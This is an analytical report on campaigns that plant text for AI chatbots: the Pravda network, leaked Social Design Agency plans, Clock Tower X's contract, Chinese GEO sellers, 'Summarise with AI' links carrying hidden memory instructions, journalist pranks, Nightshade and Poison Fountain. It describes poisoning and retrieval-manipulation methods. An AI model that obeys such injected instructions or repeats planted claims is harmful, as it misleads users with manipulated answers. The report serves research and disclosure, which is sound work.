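A program collects posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translates them where necessary and publishes them under headings for a particular country. VIGINUM found no original writing. Each article names its source at the bottom, so researchers can count the sources. About 80 per cent of the sources in NDR's analysis were Telegram channels. DFRLab found that the Russian news agency TASS was the largest single source across the whole network, with 136,000 articles. One French-language Telegram channel supplied 53,600, almost as many as the state broadcaster RT.

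The network copies selectively. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es followed 25 Telegram channels and found that a third of the channels' posts ended up on the network's Spanish sites (Maldita.es' *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025)). One channel with about 25,000 subscribers supplied more than 9,000 posts between November 2024 and May 2025.

Nobody seems to check the translations. VIGINUM found a French article that called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The American Sunlight Project often found BRICS, the group of countries that includes Brazil and Russia, spelled "BRIKS", as in Russian. When the operators added an English version to most of the other sites, the same English article began to appear at many addresses. The Syria and North Korea sites, for example, showed identical stories.

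The sites make some effort to be found. When VIGINUM tested Google searches, the French site did not rank well for "France Ukraine" but came first for an odd query, "leader palestine syndicate". Few pages match such a query, but a site that adds thousands of articles a week has a good chance of having one that does. The pages also contain tags that list their other language versions for search engines. A sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for crawlers, would also help search engines find the pages. But many publishing tools create sitemaps automatically, so finding one would reveal little about the intended audience.

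Few people visit the network's sites. The five original sites had about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, according to estimates from the traffic-analysis company Similarweb. The later US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. In January 2025 that site published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. At that rate, it would have published about 56 articles for every visit in December.

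The network's social media accounts also have few followers. The American Sunlight Project found 67 Telegram channels, with a median of eight subscribers and a maximum of 864.

### Who runs the sites

There is strong evidence that TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, built and ran the sites. The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) reports that archived copies of some of the older sites carried TigerWeb's logo beside the words "development and technical support". Earlier copies gave an email address belonging to the company's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb's website also had a page whose address included the name of one of the wartime sites. The Pravda sites share an icon and a near-identical design with the wartime sites, and run on neighbouring servers.

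It is not known who pays TigerWeb. VIGINUM suggested that it might be a contractor for an unidentified client, possibly within Russia's wider propaganda system. It noted similarities to Inforos, a set of websites that the US government says Russian military intelligence runs. Both networks created many sites in 2013, very few in the next five years, and many more around the start of 2019. VIGINUM also said that TigerWeb may have paused because Shevchenko took another job and then set up his company. The agency could not confirm a direct link to Inforos.

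El Español's *La granja de 'bots' rusa en Crimea que entrena a la IA* (2026) calls the Rotenberg brothers, two oligarchs close to Vladimir Putin, the network's "financial umbrella". The connection is through Shevchenko, who worked until 2016 for Krymtechnologii, a state IT company in Crimea. A firm linked to the Rotenberg family later bought the company, but volny.centrum.cz dates the sale to 2020–2021. El Español also reports that TigerWeb and Krymtechnologii share technical infrastructure, which deserves investigation but does not show who funds the network.

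The EU sanctioned Shevchenko in July 2025. The sanctions show that European governments hold him responsible for the network, but not who gives him instructions or what those instructions are.

### Where the figure of 3.6 million articles comes from

The American Sunlight Project's estimate of "more than 3.6 million" articles a year, the most quoted number about the network, is based on a small sample. In January and February 2025, the project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours. The total was 2,134 articles, an average of 213.4 per site. Multiplying by 97 gives about 20,700 articles every two days (the published report has 20,273, apparently a slip), or about 3.8 million a year.

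The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten sites, whose output varies widely. The standard error is about half the estimate. The Guinea-Bissau site published three articles and the Serbian-language site published 1,112, more than half of the sample's total. Without the Serbian-language site, the same method would give about 2 million articles a year. The researchers thought their figure was too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the US site, which published more than all ten sampled sites together.

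NewsGuard then used the figure in its March 2025 report. As quoted by Seed Daily, the report said that "3,600,000 articles in 2024" were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". NewsGuard had turned a yearly rate based on a few days in early 2025 into a count for 2024, when the network had fewer sites for most of the year. It had also turned an estimate of how much the network published into a claim about what chatbots had absorbed.

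The 2024 count is also hard to reconcile with DFRLab's total of just over 3.7 million articles by April 2025. If 3.6 million of those were from 2024, only about 100,000 would be left for all of 2023 and the first months of 2025. Yet the five original sites published more than 150,000 in the summer of 2023 alone. The 2024 figure could still be right if DFRLab's dataset was missing many articles, which is possible given CheckFirst's much larger later total.

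### The case for a machine audience

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" in its report of 26 February 2025, whose primary author was Sophia Freuden, according to EU DisinfoLab. The researchers started from the fact that the network published a huge amount but had very few readers. Its sites had no search function, pictures overlapped, and scrolling often failed. RT, by comparison, has clear menus and attractive pages, so Russian propagandists evidently know how to build a site for people. The researchers concluded that the network's most likely audience was automated.

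The researchers used "automated" to mean both search-engine crawlers and the programs that collect text for language models. Search engines send people to websites, so a site built for their crawlers may still be meant for human readers. The researchers also proposed two other motives. The network might be trying to saturate the web so that people come across its stories more often, or to make the stories more believable by repeating them in many places. They wrote that all three motives could apply at once, and said only that the network "may" be engaged in LLM grooming.

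Others have been less cautious about the network's purpose. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) states that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. It also reports finding the network's pages in Common Crawl, but that archive collects pages from all kinds of websites, so their presence there is not evidence of the owner's intent. El Español claims that the network "ignores humans" altogether, and Bews concluded that the German articles were primarily for chatbots.

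Supporters of this view often cite John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who talked about changing "worldwide AI". The Decoder also quotes him telling a conference that more varied information has more influence on how future AI is trained. Dougan is a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. According to NewsGuard, he runs a separate network of about 300 websites. The EU has sanctioned him too.

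Dougan is connected to the Pravda network mainly through its content. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) links him to Storm-1516, a campaign that produces staged videos and other fakes. One of its videos supposedly showed Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump, and chatbots that repeated the story cited Pravda articles. But the network copies from many sources, so carrying the story doesn't show that Dougan has any say in how it works. EK Stratcom Centre, a group of Russian exiles that advises Western governments, believes he has some part in the network's influence on AI, according to volny.centrum.cz. No public evidence shows him designing or directing the Pravda sites.

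*„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), published by the German newsroom Correctiv in November 2026, reported that a hack of Dougan's systems had revealed his financiers and the extent of his work for Russia. That undermines his repeated denials of government ties. But his remarks would be good evidence about the Pravda network only if someone showed that he works with TigerWeb or its client.

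### Search traffic, cheap automation and contractors

Search optimisation, or designing pages to rank well in search engines, is an obvious alternative explanation because TigerWeb sells it, advertising its skill at "elevating sites to the top of Google or Yandex". Publishing thousands of articles on current events is a crude but familiar way to appear in results for rare searches. VIGINUM saw the network as another way to distribute Russian state media stories in countries that had banned RT and Sputnik, which requires human readers.

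This explanation fits the early sites better than the later ones. The five original sites were publishing about 51,000 articles a month in summer 2023, and they had about 154,000 visits in total that November. If output stayed the same, that is about three visits per article, which is low but might be acceptable to some publishers. The US site had 955 visits, which should have alarmed a company that cared about search traffic.

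The network may have kept growing anyway because automation made new editions cheap. Once the copying and translation software works, another edition costs little more than a web address and some server space. On 29 November 2018, long before the Pravda sites existed, TigerWeb registered 30 portals in a few minutes. The Basque-language site did not seem to have any news specific to the Basque Country when the American Sunlight Project looked at it. Somebody aiming at Basque readers would probably have included some, so the site may have come from a program working through a list of languages.

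TigerWeb may also be working for a client who pays for volume. A contractor in that position can report the number of articles, languages and countries covered, and has little reason to fix the sites' scrolling. The network's 12 working X accounts all followed one another, and four had exactly 18 followers. Having accounts follow one another is a common way to make new ones look less empty, and it would also give the contractor follower counts to report. But nobody has published a contract or a report to a client, so this explanation is a guess based on how such work often goes.

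Advertising income is a less likely motive, because the Pravda network has far too few visitors to earn much from ads. The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026) describes other sites whose owners probably publish false stories mainly for money. They use clickbait headlines and at least 34 fake Facebook pages to attract visitors.

### What the evidence favours

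Low readership fits all of these explanations. *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that Matryoshka, another Russian campaign, targeted voters in Germany's 2026 state elections with fake media reports and reached hardly anyone. Its operators clearly wanted human readers but failed to get them. Poor usability is slightly better evidence for a machine audience, since misplaced pictures don't affect a crawler, but a careless contractor might also leave pictures in the wrong place.

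The network's age counts against the idea that its operators designed it for chatbots. VIGINUM found that the network's older sites worked by the same logic as the Pravda sites, especially the ones for Ukraine, which the operators began setting up in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The American Sunlight Project pointed out that the first Pravda address dates from February 2023, three months after the release, but the Pravda sites look like a continuation of the older ones. The operators could have become interested in chatbots later.

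Some of the timing also suggests a human audience. If the web addresses registered at the end of May 2024 were meant to influence the European election in June, they were registered far too late to affect a model's training. They could still have reached voters directly or through a chatbot that searched the web. DFRLab found that posting also rose around elections and other major news events, though a program that copies news will publish more on busy days whatever its purpose.

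Someone has also tried to bring people to the sites. Starting in October 2023, another Russian campaign used 304 automated X accounts to share six Pravda articles. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* later counted 2,018 tweets promoting the network's main address in three months. Neither finding shows that TigerWeb organised the promotion, but whoever posted the articles on X probably did not think they were only for machines.

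Many developers remove duplicates from their training data, so an expert trying to poison a model would have varied the wording of the copies. Verbatim copies fit better with cheap automation or payment by volume, although the operators may be trying to poison models without knowing how developers filter text.

The best evidence for a machine audience is that the network kept adding sites after two years of failing to attract people. An English-speaking reader gains almost nothing from finding the same story in English on dozens of country sites, but each copy is another page for a crawler to find. Even so, the operators may have been targeting Google's crawler, and the extra copies cost them almost nothing.

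A page at the top of the search results for a rare query can reach both people and chatbots that search the web. The design of the sites therefore isn't enough to tell which audience the operator wanted.

The most likely explanation is that TigerWeb built a cheap system for spreading propaganda through search engines, and that somebody later saw influence on chatbots as a bonus. Influencing AI may since have become the main reason to fund it, but showing that would take instructions, invoices or messages from the people involved. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* reports that leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a different Russian organisation, list chatbots as a target. Nobody has published a comparable plan from TigerWeb or its client.

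## Leaked plans and disclosed contracts to influence chatbots

A planning file from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Kremlin contractor in Moscow, sets a monthly target for "training" AI platforms. This is much more direct evidence of intent than the Pravda network's low readership. The US, Britain and the EU have sanctioned the agency. According to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), an FBI agent testified in 2024 that SDA was under the "direction and control" of Russia's presidential administration.

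The file became public in May 2026. Unknown hackers said they had broken into the agency's network and published many documents, according to Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026). *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files that Bloomberg reviewed, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, including project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites.

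### The plan to "train" six AI platforms

The planning file lists eight projects, among them a fake think tank and a system for tracking French opposition politicians. Two others are "self-populating knowledge bases", which are lookalikes of Wikipedia for Germany and Armenia. According to the translation in Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, the servers were running, and the databases already held over 200,000 pages for Germany and over 50,000 for Armenia. The monthly targets were the same for both countries:

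- edit 100 articles
- make 100 images for them
- promote the edited articles in search engines through "behavioural factors" (200)
- "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles (500)

In Russian search marketing, "behavioural factors" are signals such as clicks and time spent on a page. Marketers who use them to promote a page usually fake visits to it.

The design implies that most of the 200,000 pages are copies of Wikipedia articles, which would contain no propaganda until somebody edited them. At 100 articles a month, the agency would edit 1,200 in a year, or 0.6 per cent of the German database. The unedited pages would mainly help the site pass for a real encyclopedia.

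The file doesn't define "training" or specify what the 500 refers to. SDA can't adjust the weights of ChatGPT or any other company's model. It could publish pages and wait for crawlers to collect them, but that would hardly need a separate monthly quota. The number seems more like a quota for staff tasks, such as asking chatbots about a politician and directing them to an edited article. If a developer later used those conversations in post-training, they might have a small effect on a future model. Otherwise, they would probably change little outside the conversations.

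Armenia's Fact Investigation Platform first reported on some of the files. According to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*, it found that the agency wanted to push selected pages up the search results so that systems such as ChatGPT would give answers about politicians that suited the Kremlin. This would rely on retrieval, without poisoning any training data.

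Other accounts made the plan sound bigger or more successful. *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, osna.fm's summary of a report by the German news site T-Online, mixed up two of the targets. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, described the plan as if it had already had an effect.

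| In the planning file | In another account |
|---|---|
| The Armenian database holds over 50,000 pages | The goal is more than 50,000 clone websites (JAMnews) |
| The Armenian database holds over 50,000 pages | The clone contains more than 50,000 edited pages (Media.am) |
| Staff should edit 100 German articles a month | Staff plan to edit about 500 a month (osna.fm) |
| Staff should "train" six AI platforms | The campaign is "directly influencing AI outputs" (OECD) |

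### The Wikipedia lookalikes for Armenia

A separate proposal described the Armenian site in more detail. The agency would clone Wikipedia, watch which pages attracted the most readers, and add links and blocks of text to them. One page would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. Media.am mentions new sections on the pages for Yerevan and the judicial system that would discredit some politicians or promote others.

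The proposal's metadata gives a date of 14 April 2026, less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election on 7 June. The agency promised up to 5,000 visitors a day within three months. If the three months began in mid-April, the deadline would have been mid-July, more than a month after the vote. The plan also came too late to affect a newly trained model before the election, though not too late to affect a chatbot that uses a search engine.

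Part of the project already existed by then. Baker and Bengani found three websites, registered in January, that shared an internet address and carried Russian-language pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia. One was called Spyurk, the Armenian word for diaspora. Its page on the diaspora appeared to come from Russian Wikipedia but left out references to the break-up of the Soviet Union.

Several details connect Spyurk to SDA. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide Russia's role, and Spyurk's hosting company had an office there. News sites run by SNG-Media, which works with SDA according to a leaked brochure, credited Spyurk for pictures that were available on Wikipedia or elsewhere. gnidaproject's *Disinformation update* also reports that The Insider identified Spyurk as the planned clone before Bloomberg did. The evidence for a German site is much weaker, because the planning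 file doesn't name one that an outsider could look for.

The provider suspended the three Armenian sites on 9 June, two days after the election. The sites could have been online for up to five months, so crawlers may have copied them. The provider did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a frequent target of Russian false stories, won the election decisively. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) found that Armenian media had been resilient to content from Russia. This suggests that the wider campaign had a limited effect, but it doesn't show what answers Armenian voters got from chatbots. To find that out, somebody would have had to question the chatbots in Armenian and Russian while the sites were online.

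Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that such a clone could become popular without many editors to keep it up to date. A shortage of editors matters less if the agency only needs a few pages to rank well for a few politicians' names. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, was more worried about small languages, where AI companies may have too few specialists to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

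### Whether the files are genuine

Most of the documents have no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine, partly because some resembled SDA documents that the US Justice Department and European media had disclosed in 2024. osna.fm reports that Thomas Rid, a disinformation expert at Johns Hopkins University, also assumed the leak was genuine. Germany's domestic intelligence agency said it was still assessing the leak.

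Style is fairly weak evidence, because a forger could have studied the earlier leak. Bloomberg's technical check is stronger evidence. Screenshots of the operation's publishing system showed 42 websites, and Bloomberg used historical records of internet addresses to confirm that all of them had existed. Almost all were hosted at one Russian address that also appears in the documents.

In September 2025, a group left pigs' heads outside mosques and cultural centres around Paris, and courts in Serbia later convicted three men. The leak also includes a report on the operation, with previously unpublished photographs of the heads before the group delivered them. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, the chats seem to come from the account of Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration.

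Together, these checks make it very likely that most of the material is real, though Media.am warned that the hackers could have mixed in forgeries. Laine and colleagues add that many files have no named author, so it is sometimes unclear whether a file came from SDA, the presidential administration or somewhere else.

### Why a contractor would overstate its results

A genuine document can contain false claims. The planning file is partly a progress report and partly a list of targets, and the Armenian document is a proposal. The agency had reason to exaggerate in both because it depended on officials for funding. In the chats, Zakharova appears to oversee money and waits for approval from "SVK", apparently Sergei Kiriyenko, the deputy head of the presidential administration.

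SDA's fondness for self-promotion was already documented. An earlier leak included a video in the style of a film trailer (Laine and Morozova, 2024), in which the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, sits at a computer in a camouflage-patterned hoodie while text about "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" flashes across the screen.

Reports on finished campaigns deserve similar caution. One claims 86 million views for a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai. It attributes 10 million of those views to 19 "project contractors" who shared the story. A view may only mean that someone scrolled past, so the figure doesn't show how many people believed the story. Gnidaproject thinks the report came from Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the story, and not from SDA.

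The dates are another reason for doubt. Bloomberg dates the document with the German targets to 15 January 2026. The matching targets suggest that this is the planning file, which described the think tank's English website as launched. Yet Laine and colleagues found that the web address shown in the leak was registered only on 30 March. The agency may have updated the file later, used another address first, or reported a launch that hadn't happened.

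The AI target would be especially easy to meet on paper. An employee can log 500 rounds of "training" a month without changing any chatbot's answers, and a Kremlin official would struggle to check whether the answers had changed. Publicity can also count as success. The report on the pigs' heads ends with a long list of news articles about the attack, and according to a leaked message, taking part in influence campaigns makes Russia look more powerful. By that standard, headlines about Russia corrupting chatbots are useful to SDA even if no chatbot has changed.

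The file is strong evidence that SDA wanted to influence AI systems. The file's page counts are plausible but unverified. The admission that the databases were still incomplete is more believable than a boast, because it made the agency look less successful to its client.

### Clock Tower X's contract with Israel

Clock Tower X, an American firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, is one of a small group of contractors working to improve Israel's image in the US. The terms of its work for Israel are public because the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires anyone doing such work for a foreign government to register with the US Justice Department and file the contract.

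Parscale registered on 18 September 2025. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the contract was worth $6 million and ran until 31 December. The money came through the advertising group Havas. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported that the stated purpose was a nationwide campaign "to combat antisemitism", with at least 80 per cent of the content made for young audiences and a goal of 50 million digital impressions a month.

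One of Clock Tower X's tasks under the contract was to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the name of the models behind ChatGPT, though the contract may have meant chatbots in general. It is unclear from the wording whether the websites were meant to influence training or search results. Clock Tower X had little more than three months to deliver, so it could hardly have relied on training. The contract also included monthly search optimisation, and Parscale confirmed that he was using front websites to manipulate search engines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

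Poulson reports in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that a 26 December filing raised Clock Tower X's fee to $9 million. By then the firm had made roughly 100 filings and was using at least nine brands. Clock Tower X (2026) filed an agreement with Havas in June, and the U.S. Department of Justice lists an amendment and more campaign material from July. The Quincy Institute, a US think tank, calls the attempt to shape chatbots' answers the most novel part of Israel's recent influence spending in the US.

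The filings are strong evidence that the work took place. In late February 2026, the US and Israel began a military campaign against Iran. Within days, the firm's websites were publishing articles that said Iranians had celebrated the strikes, according to Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026). Some of the material drew few viewers. Clock Tower X filed a screenshot of a video channel called Allies for Peace, which had 57 videos and 739 subscribers. One recent video had about 10,000 views, but three others had 108, 42 and 16.

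The higher fee doesn't show that any chatbot changed its answers, because it covered a whole campaign and no separate price for the GPT task is public. The contract also measures performance by "sentiment movement" among the people the content reaches. If young Americans became more sympathetic to Israel, the client couldn't tell whether a chatbot, a TikTok video or the news had persuaded them. An article that Clock Tower X filed in February 2026 contains a link tagged as coming from ChatGPT, but this suggests that the writer used the chatbot for research, not that the article influenced it.

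### Public relations and covert operations

Clock Tower X has told the US government who its client is, and its material is labeled as distributed "on behalf of the State of Israel". SDA planned to hide its part in the Armenian site. Another Russian project, Ruwiki, is an encyclopedia copied from Wikipedia that openly presents itself as Russian, while calling the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, a "provocation".

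Readers can see from a label who paid for a page, but a disclosed campaign can still be an attempt at data poisoning, and a covert one may be meant only to influence search results.

The label may also fail to reach people who use a chatbot. Clock Tower X filed an article from the website Allyvia in which the label appears at the bottom, below the copyright notice. Programs that extract the main text of a web page often discard what is at the bottom, so a chatbot could repeat the article's argument without having received the line that names Israel as the client.

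## Companies, pranksters and protesters who plant text for AI systems

Clock Tower X promised to provide Israel with websites that would shape chatbots' answers, and many companies now buy a similar service for their products. Sellers call it generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. Much of it is ordinary marketing, in which a firm publishes accurate pages that a chatbot can easily find and quote, but some sellers publish invented reviews and rankings. Their clients want to appear in answers within days or weeks, so these sellers depend on chatbots retrieving the pages when responding to a question.

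### The invented wristband

On 15 March 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, exposed this trade in its annual consumer-rights programme. An industry insider showed its reporters how to promote a nonexistent smart wristband, the Apollo-9. According to CCTV's text, which Huanqiu published as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, he bought a program called Liqing on a shopping site. It wrote more than ten articles about the wristband and posted two from accounts he had prepared. Two hours later he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot, relying on an article posted that morning, praised the wristband's "quantum entanglement sensing" and recommended it for older users.

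This was an easy test, because no other pages mentioned the Apollo-9. The insider then published 11 more articles over three days: eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. This time he asked for smart health wristbands in general, and two chatbots listed the Apollo-9 near the top. That is a stronger result, since the wristband was competing with real products. But CCTV did not say how many chatbots he tried, how often he asked, or which two recommended the Apollo-9.

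Some reports described the tests inaccurately. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, merged the two tests into one, so that two chatbots seemed to recommend the wristband within hours. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), another machine-written database entry, said that marketing firms were poisoning "training data", which CCTV's test did not show.

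ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model, according to Cheng. Alibaba's claim could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, because a model can reason normally from a web page that contains false information.

China Media Project (2026) noted that CCTV had staged the demonstration and that officials were already linking "AI poisoning" to attacks by hostile forces. State media therefore had a political reason to make the danger look serious. But a reporter in another country had got much the same result with different chatbots a month earlier.

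### What the sellers can prove

A seller of generative engine optimisation (GEO) named Wang told CCTV that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any AI platform. China Media Project gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that listed companies pay around 50,000 yuan a quarter to shape what chatbots tell investors about their earnings. Sellers guarantee that 80 to 90 per cent of investors who ask will see the client's version, but they can't know this because they can't see investors' conversations.

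Wang also said that he had to keep publishing because the AI platforms updated their algorithms every week and the rankings changed. This is consistent with the models retrieving what he published when they answered, since a preference learned in training would normally last until the company released a new model.

Sellers' usual evidence that a campaign worked is weak. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes how they ask a chatbot about a type of product before the campaign, when the client's brand does not appear, and again afterwards, when it does. But chatbots give different answers to the same question. Suppose a brand already appears in 20 per cent of answers and the campaign does not change that. A seller who asks once before the campaign and ten times after it still has a 71 per cent chance of finding the brand missing the first time and present at least once later.

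Competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu (2026) likewise argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a single chatbot answer can't establish that planted text had an effect. They recommend repeated tests over time, combined with records of what the seller published and when. They add that inventing a ranking or an expert review can be illegal even if no chatbot repeats it.

A later experiment gives a better idea of how often planting text works, because it includes failures that a seller would have little reason to mention. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed.

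The trade continued after the programme. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that sellers had switched to terms such as "source management" to describe their services. In September, China's advertising industry published a standard that sets out what a GEO contract may promise and where optimisation becomes manipulation, according to Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*.

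### Hidden instructions in "Summarise with AI" links

Some companies try to influence AI assistants through their users. Many websites have a "Summarise with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found buttons whose request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives this instruction as if the user had written it, and may save it with its notes on that user's preferences.

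Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The instruction goes into one user's saved notes and doesn't change the model's weights or anyone else's answers, so it is not training-data poisoning.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different instructions of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Some instructions contained whole paragraphs of advertising. The researchers traced the trend to free tools that add such buttons to a website. One tool's makers marketed it as a "growth hack".

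The links are good evidence of both attempt and intent, because wording such as "remember us as a trusted source" is clearly deliberate. Microsoft says much less about their effect. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. It doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. The count also leaves out buttons on web pages that nobody linked to in an email.

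### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. The others on the list were invented people and real journalists who had agreed to take part. Germain described the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

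Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overview summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, so Germain's page had no competition.

Gizmodo blamed AI companies for scraping the web and training their models on what they found without checking it, but the timing rules out training. As with the two-week-old Pravda article in NewsGuard's audit, a page that is only hours or a day old can't have gone through crawling, filtering and training, so the chatbot must have fetched it. If a chatbot first repeats a page a year after it appeared, timing alone can't show whether the text was learned in training or fetched, and an investigator needs other tests.

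Other pages soon changed the answers. After the BBC published Germain's story, Gizmodo found that Google's answers no longer named him, while ChatGPT's answers, after further prompting, described the claim as a joke or misinformation and linked to his page and the follow-ups. The companies may also have changed the answers manually. Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos then published a ranking with herself on top, but the attempt failed. Germain thought this was because several pages, including his BBC article, already repeated his name.

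A second page by Germain, about traffic police who hula-hoop, still influenced Google's AI Overview when his interviewer searched for it. The overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google updated its spam policy in May to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but said the change only clarified rules it already enforced.

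Germain also found companies doing the same thing in earnest. Gizmodo mentions a cannabis gummy brand that got an AI tool to say its products were "free from side effects". This claim is more worrying than the one about hot dogs because people may act on it, though one example doesn't show how common such answers are.

### The London steakhouse

In October 2024, London Reddit users began praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain many locals regard as a tourist trap. Android Authority's *Redditors game Google AI to keep favorite food spots influencer-free* (2024) traces the joke to a complaint about influencers crowding a sandwich shop at Borough Market. Another user suggested sending the influencers to the steakhouse instead. At least five more threads followed within days, according to Gizmodo, and one commenter hoped that AI would learn from the "ringing endorsement".

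Coffey (2024), in *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can't sleepwalk into a world*, wrote that the users were playing Google for a fool "and winning". The published tests support only part of this. According to Kowatek's *Annoyed Redditors tanking Google Search results illustrates perils of AI scrapers*, a reporter who asked Google for London's best steakhouse or steak sandwich got no AI Overview. But the top ordinary result for the best steak sandwich came from Reddit and included two of the joke threads. The campaign had therefore reached search results that an AI summary could later have drawn on.

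The joke may also have reached training data, since Google and OpenAI both license Reddit's posts. Nobody has shown that a model learned to recommend the steakhouse, and a model trained on the threads might equally have learned that Londoners were joking. A later article, *How a post on Reddit accidentally kickstarted the revival of Angus Steakhouse*, credits the joke with helping the chain, but customers who read about the joke in the news could have caused such a revival without AI.

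### Images that mislead a model

Unlike sellers and pranksters, protesters usually want their material to affect a model's weights. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which a University of Chicago team led by Ben Zhao released in January 2024 for artists whose work AI companies use without permission. People downloaded it about 250,000 times in the first five days. That figure doesn't show how many pictures altered with it they posted, or how many of those an AI company collected.

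Nightshade changes a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, but a model picks up features of something else. If the picture shows a dog and is captioned "dog", the model may associate it more with cats. If it trains on enough of these pictures, it starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The number needed can be small because even a huge collection contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could make Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, draw the wrong thing for a chosen word. But they did the additional training themselves and knew the altered images were in the data.

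Zhao's team says it wants to make unlicensed pictures expensive to use, so that companies would rather pay artists, and that it does not want to break models. Nightshade could achieve that aim without damaging any model if checking for altered pictures cost more than a licence.

Nightshade is a deterrent only if checking images for its changes is expensive, but in 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, a tool that detects and removes those changes. Artists also can't alter copies that a company has already collected. No publicly known case shows that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator, although a company that found such damage would have little reason to announce it.

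### Traps for crawlers

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it, so some owners set traps. Nepenthes, a trap that a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025, leads crawlers through an endless series of slow-loading pages that link only to one another. The owner can also fill these pages with nonsense from a simple program that picks each word based on which words usually follow the ones before it.

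The main purpose of a crawler trap is to waste the crawler's time. The nonsense text is also an attempt at poisoning, but probably a weak one, because corpus filters are designed to catch that kind of text. A trap can also catch a search engine's crawler, and the site may then disappear from search results.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, offers a trap for AI crawlers called AI Labyrinth. It serves AI-generated pages that the company says are based on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. A model trained on these pages would learn nothing false, so AI Labyrinth is not data poisoning, even though it feeds crawlers text written only for them.

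### Poison Fountain

The makers of Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, want to damage models. They ask website owners to pass faulty text to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism quotes their statement that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species", a view they share with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this.

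The material includes code that looks correct but contains subtle errors, according to AI Minor News Flash's *“Feed the AI Some Poison!”* (2026). This is better designed than random nonsense, because a filter that looks for clutter would probably let it through. Some supporters are motivated less by the fate of humanity than by the practical complaint that AI companies' crawlers ignore robots.txt and overload small websites.

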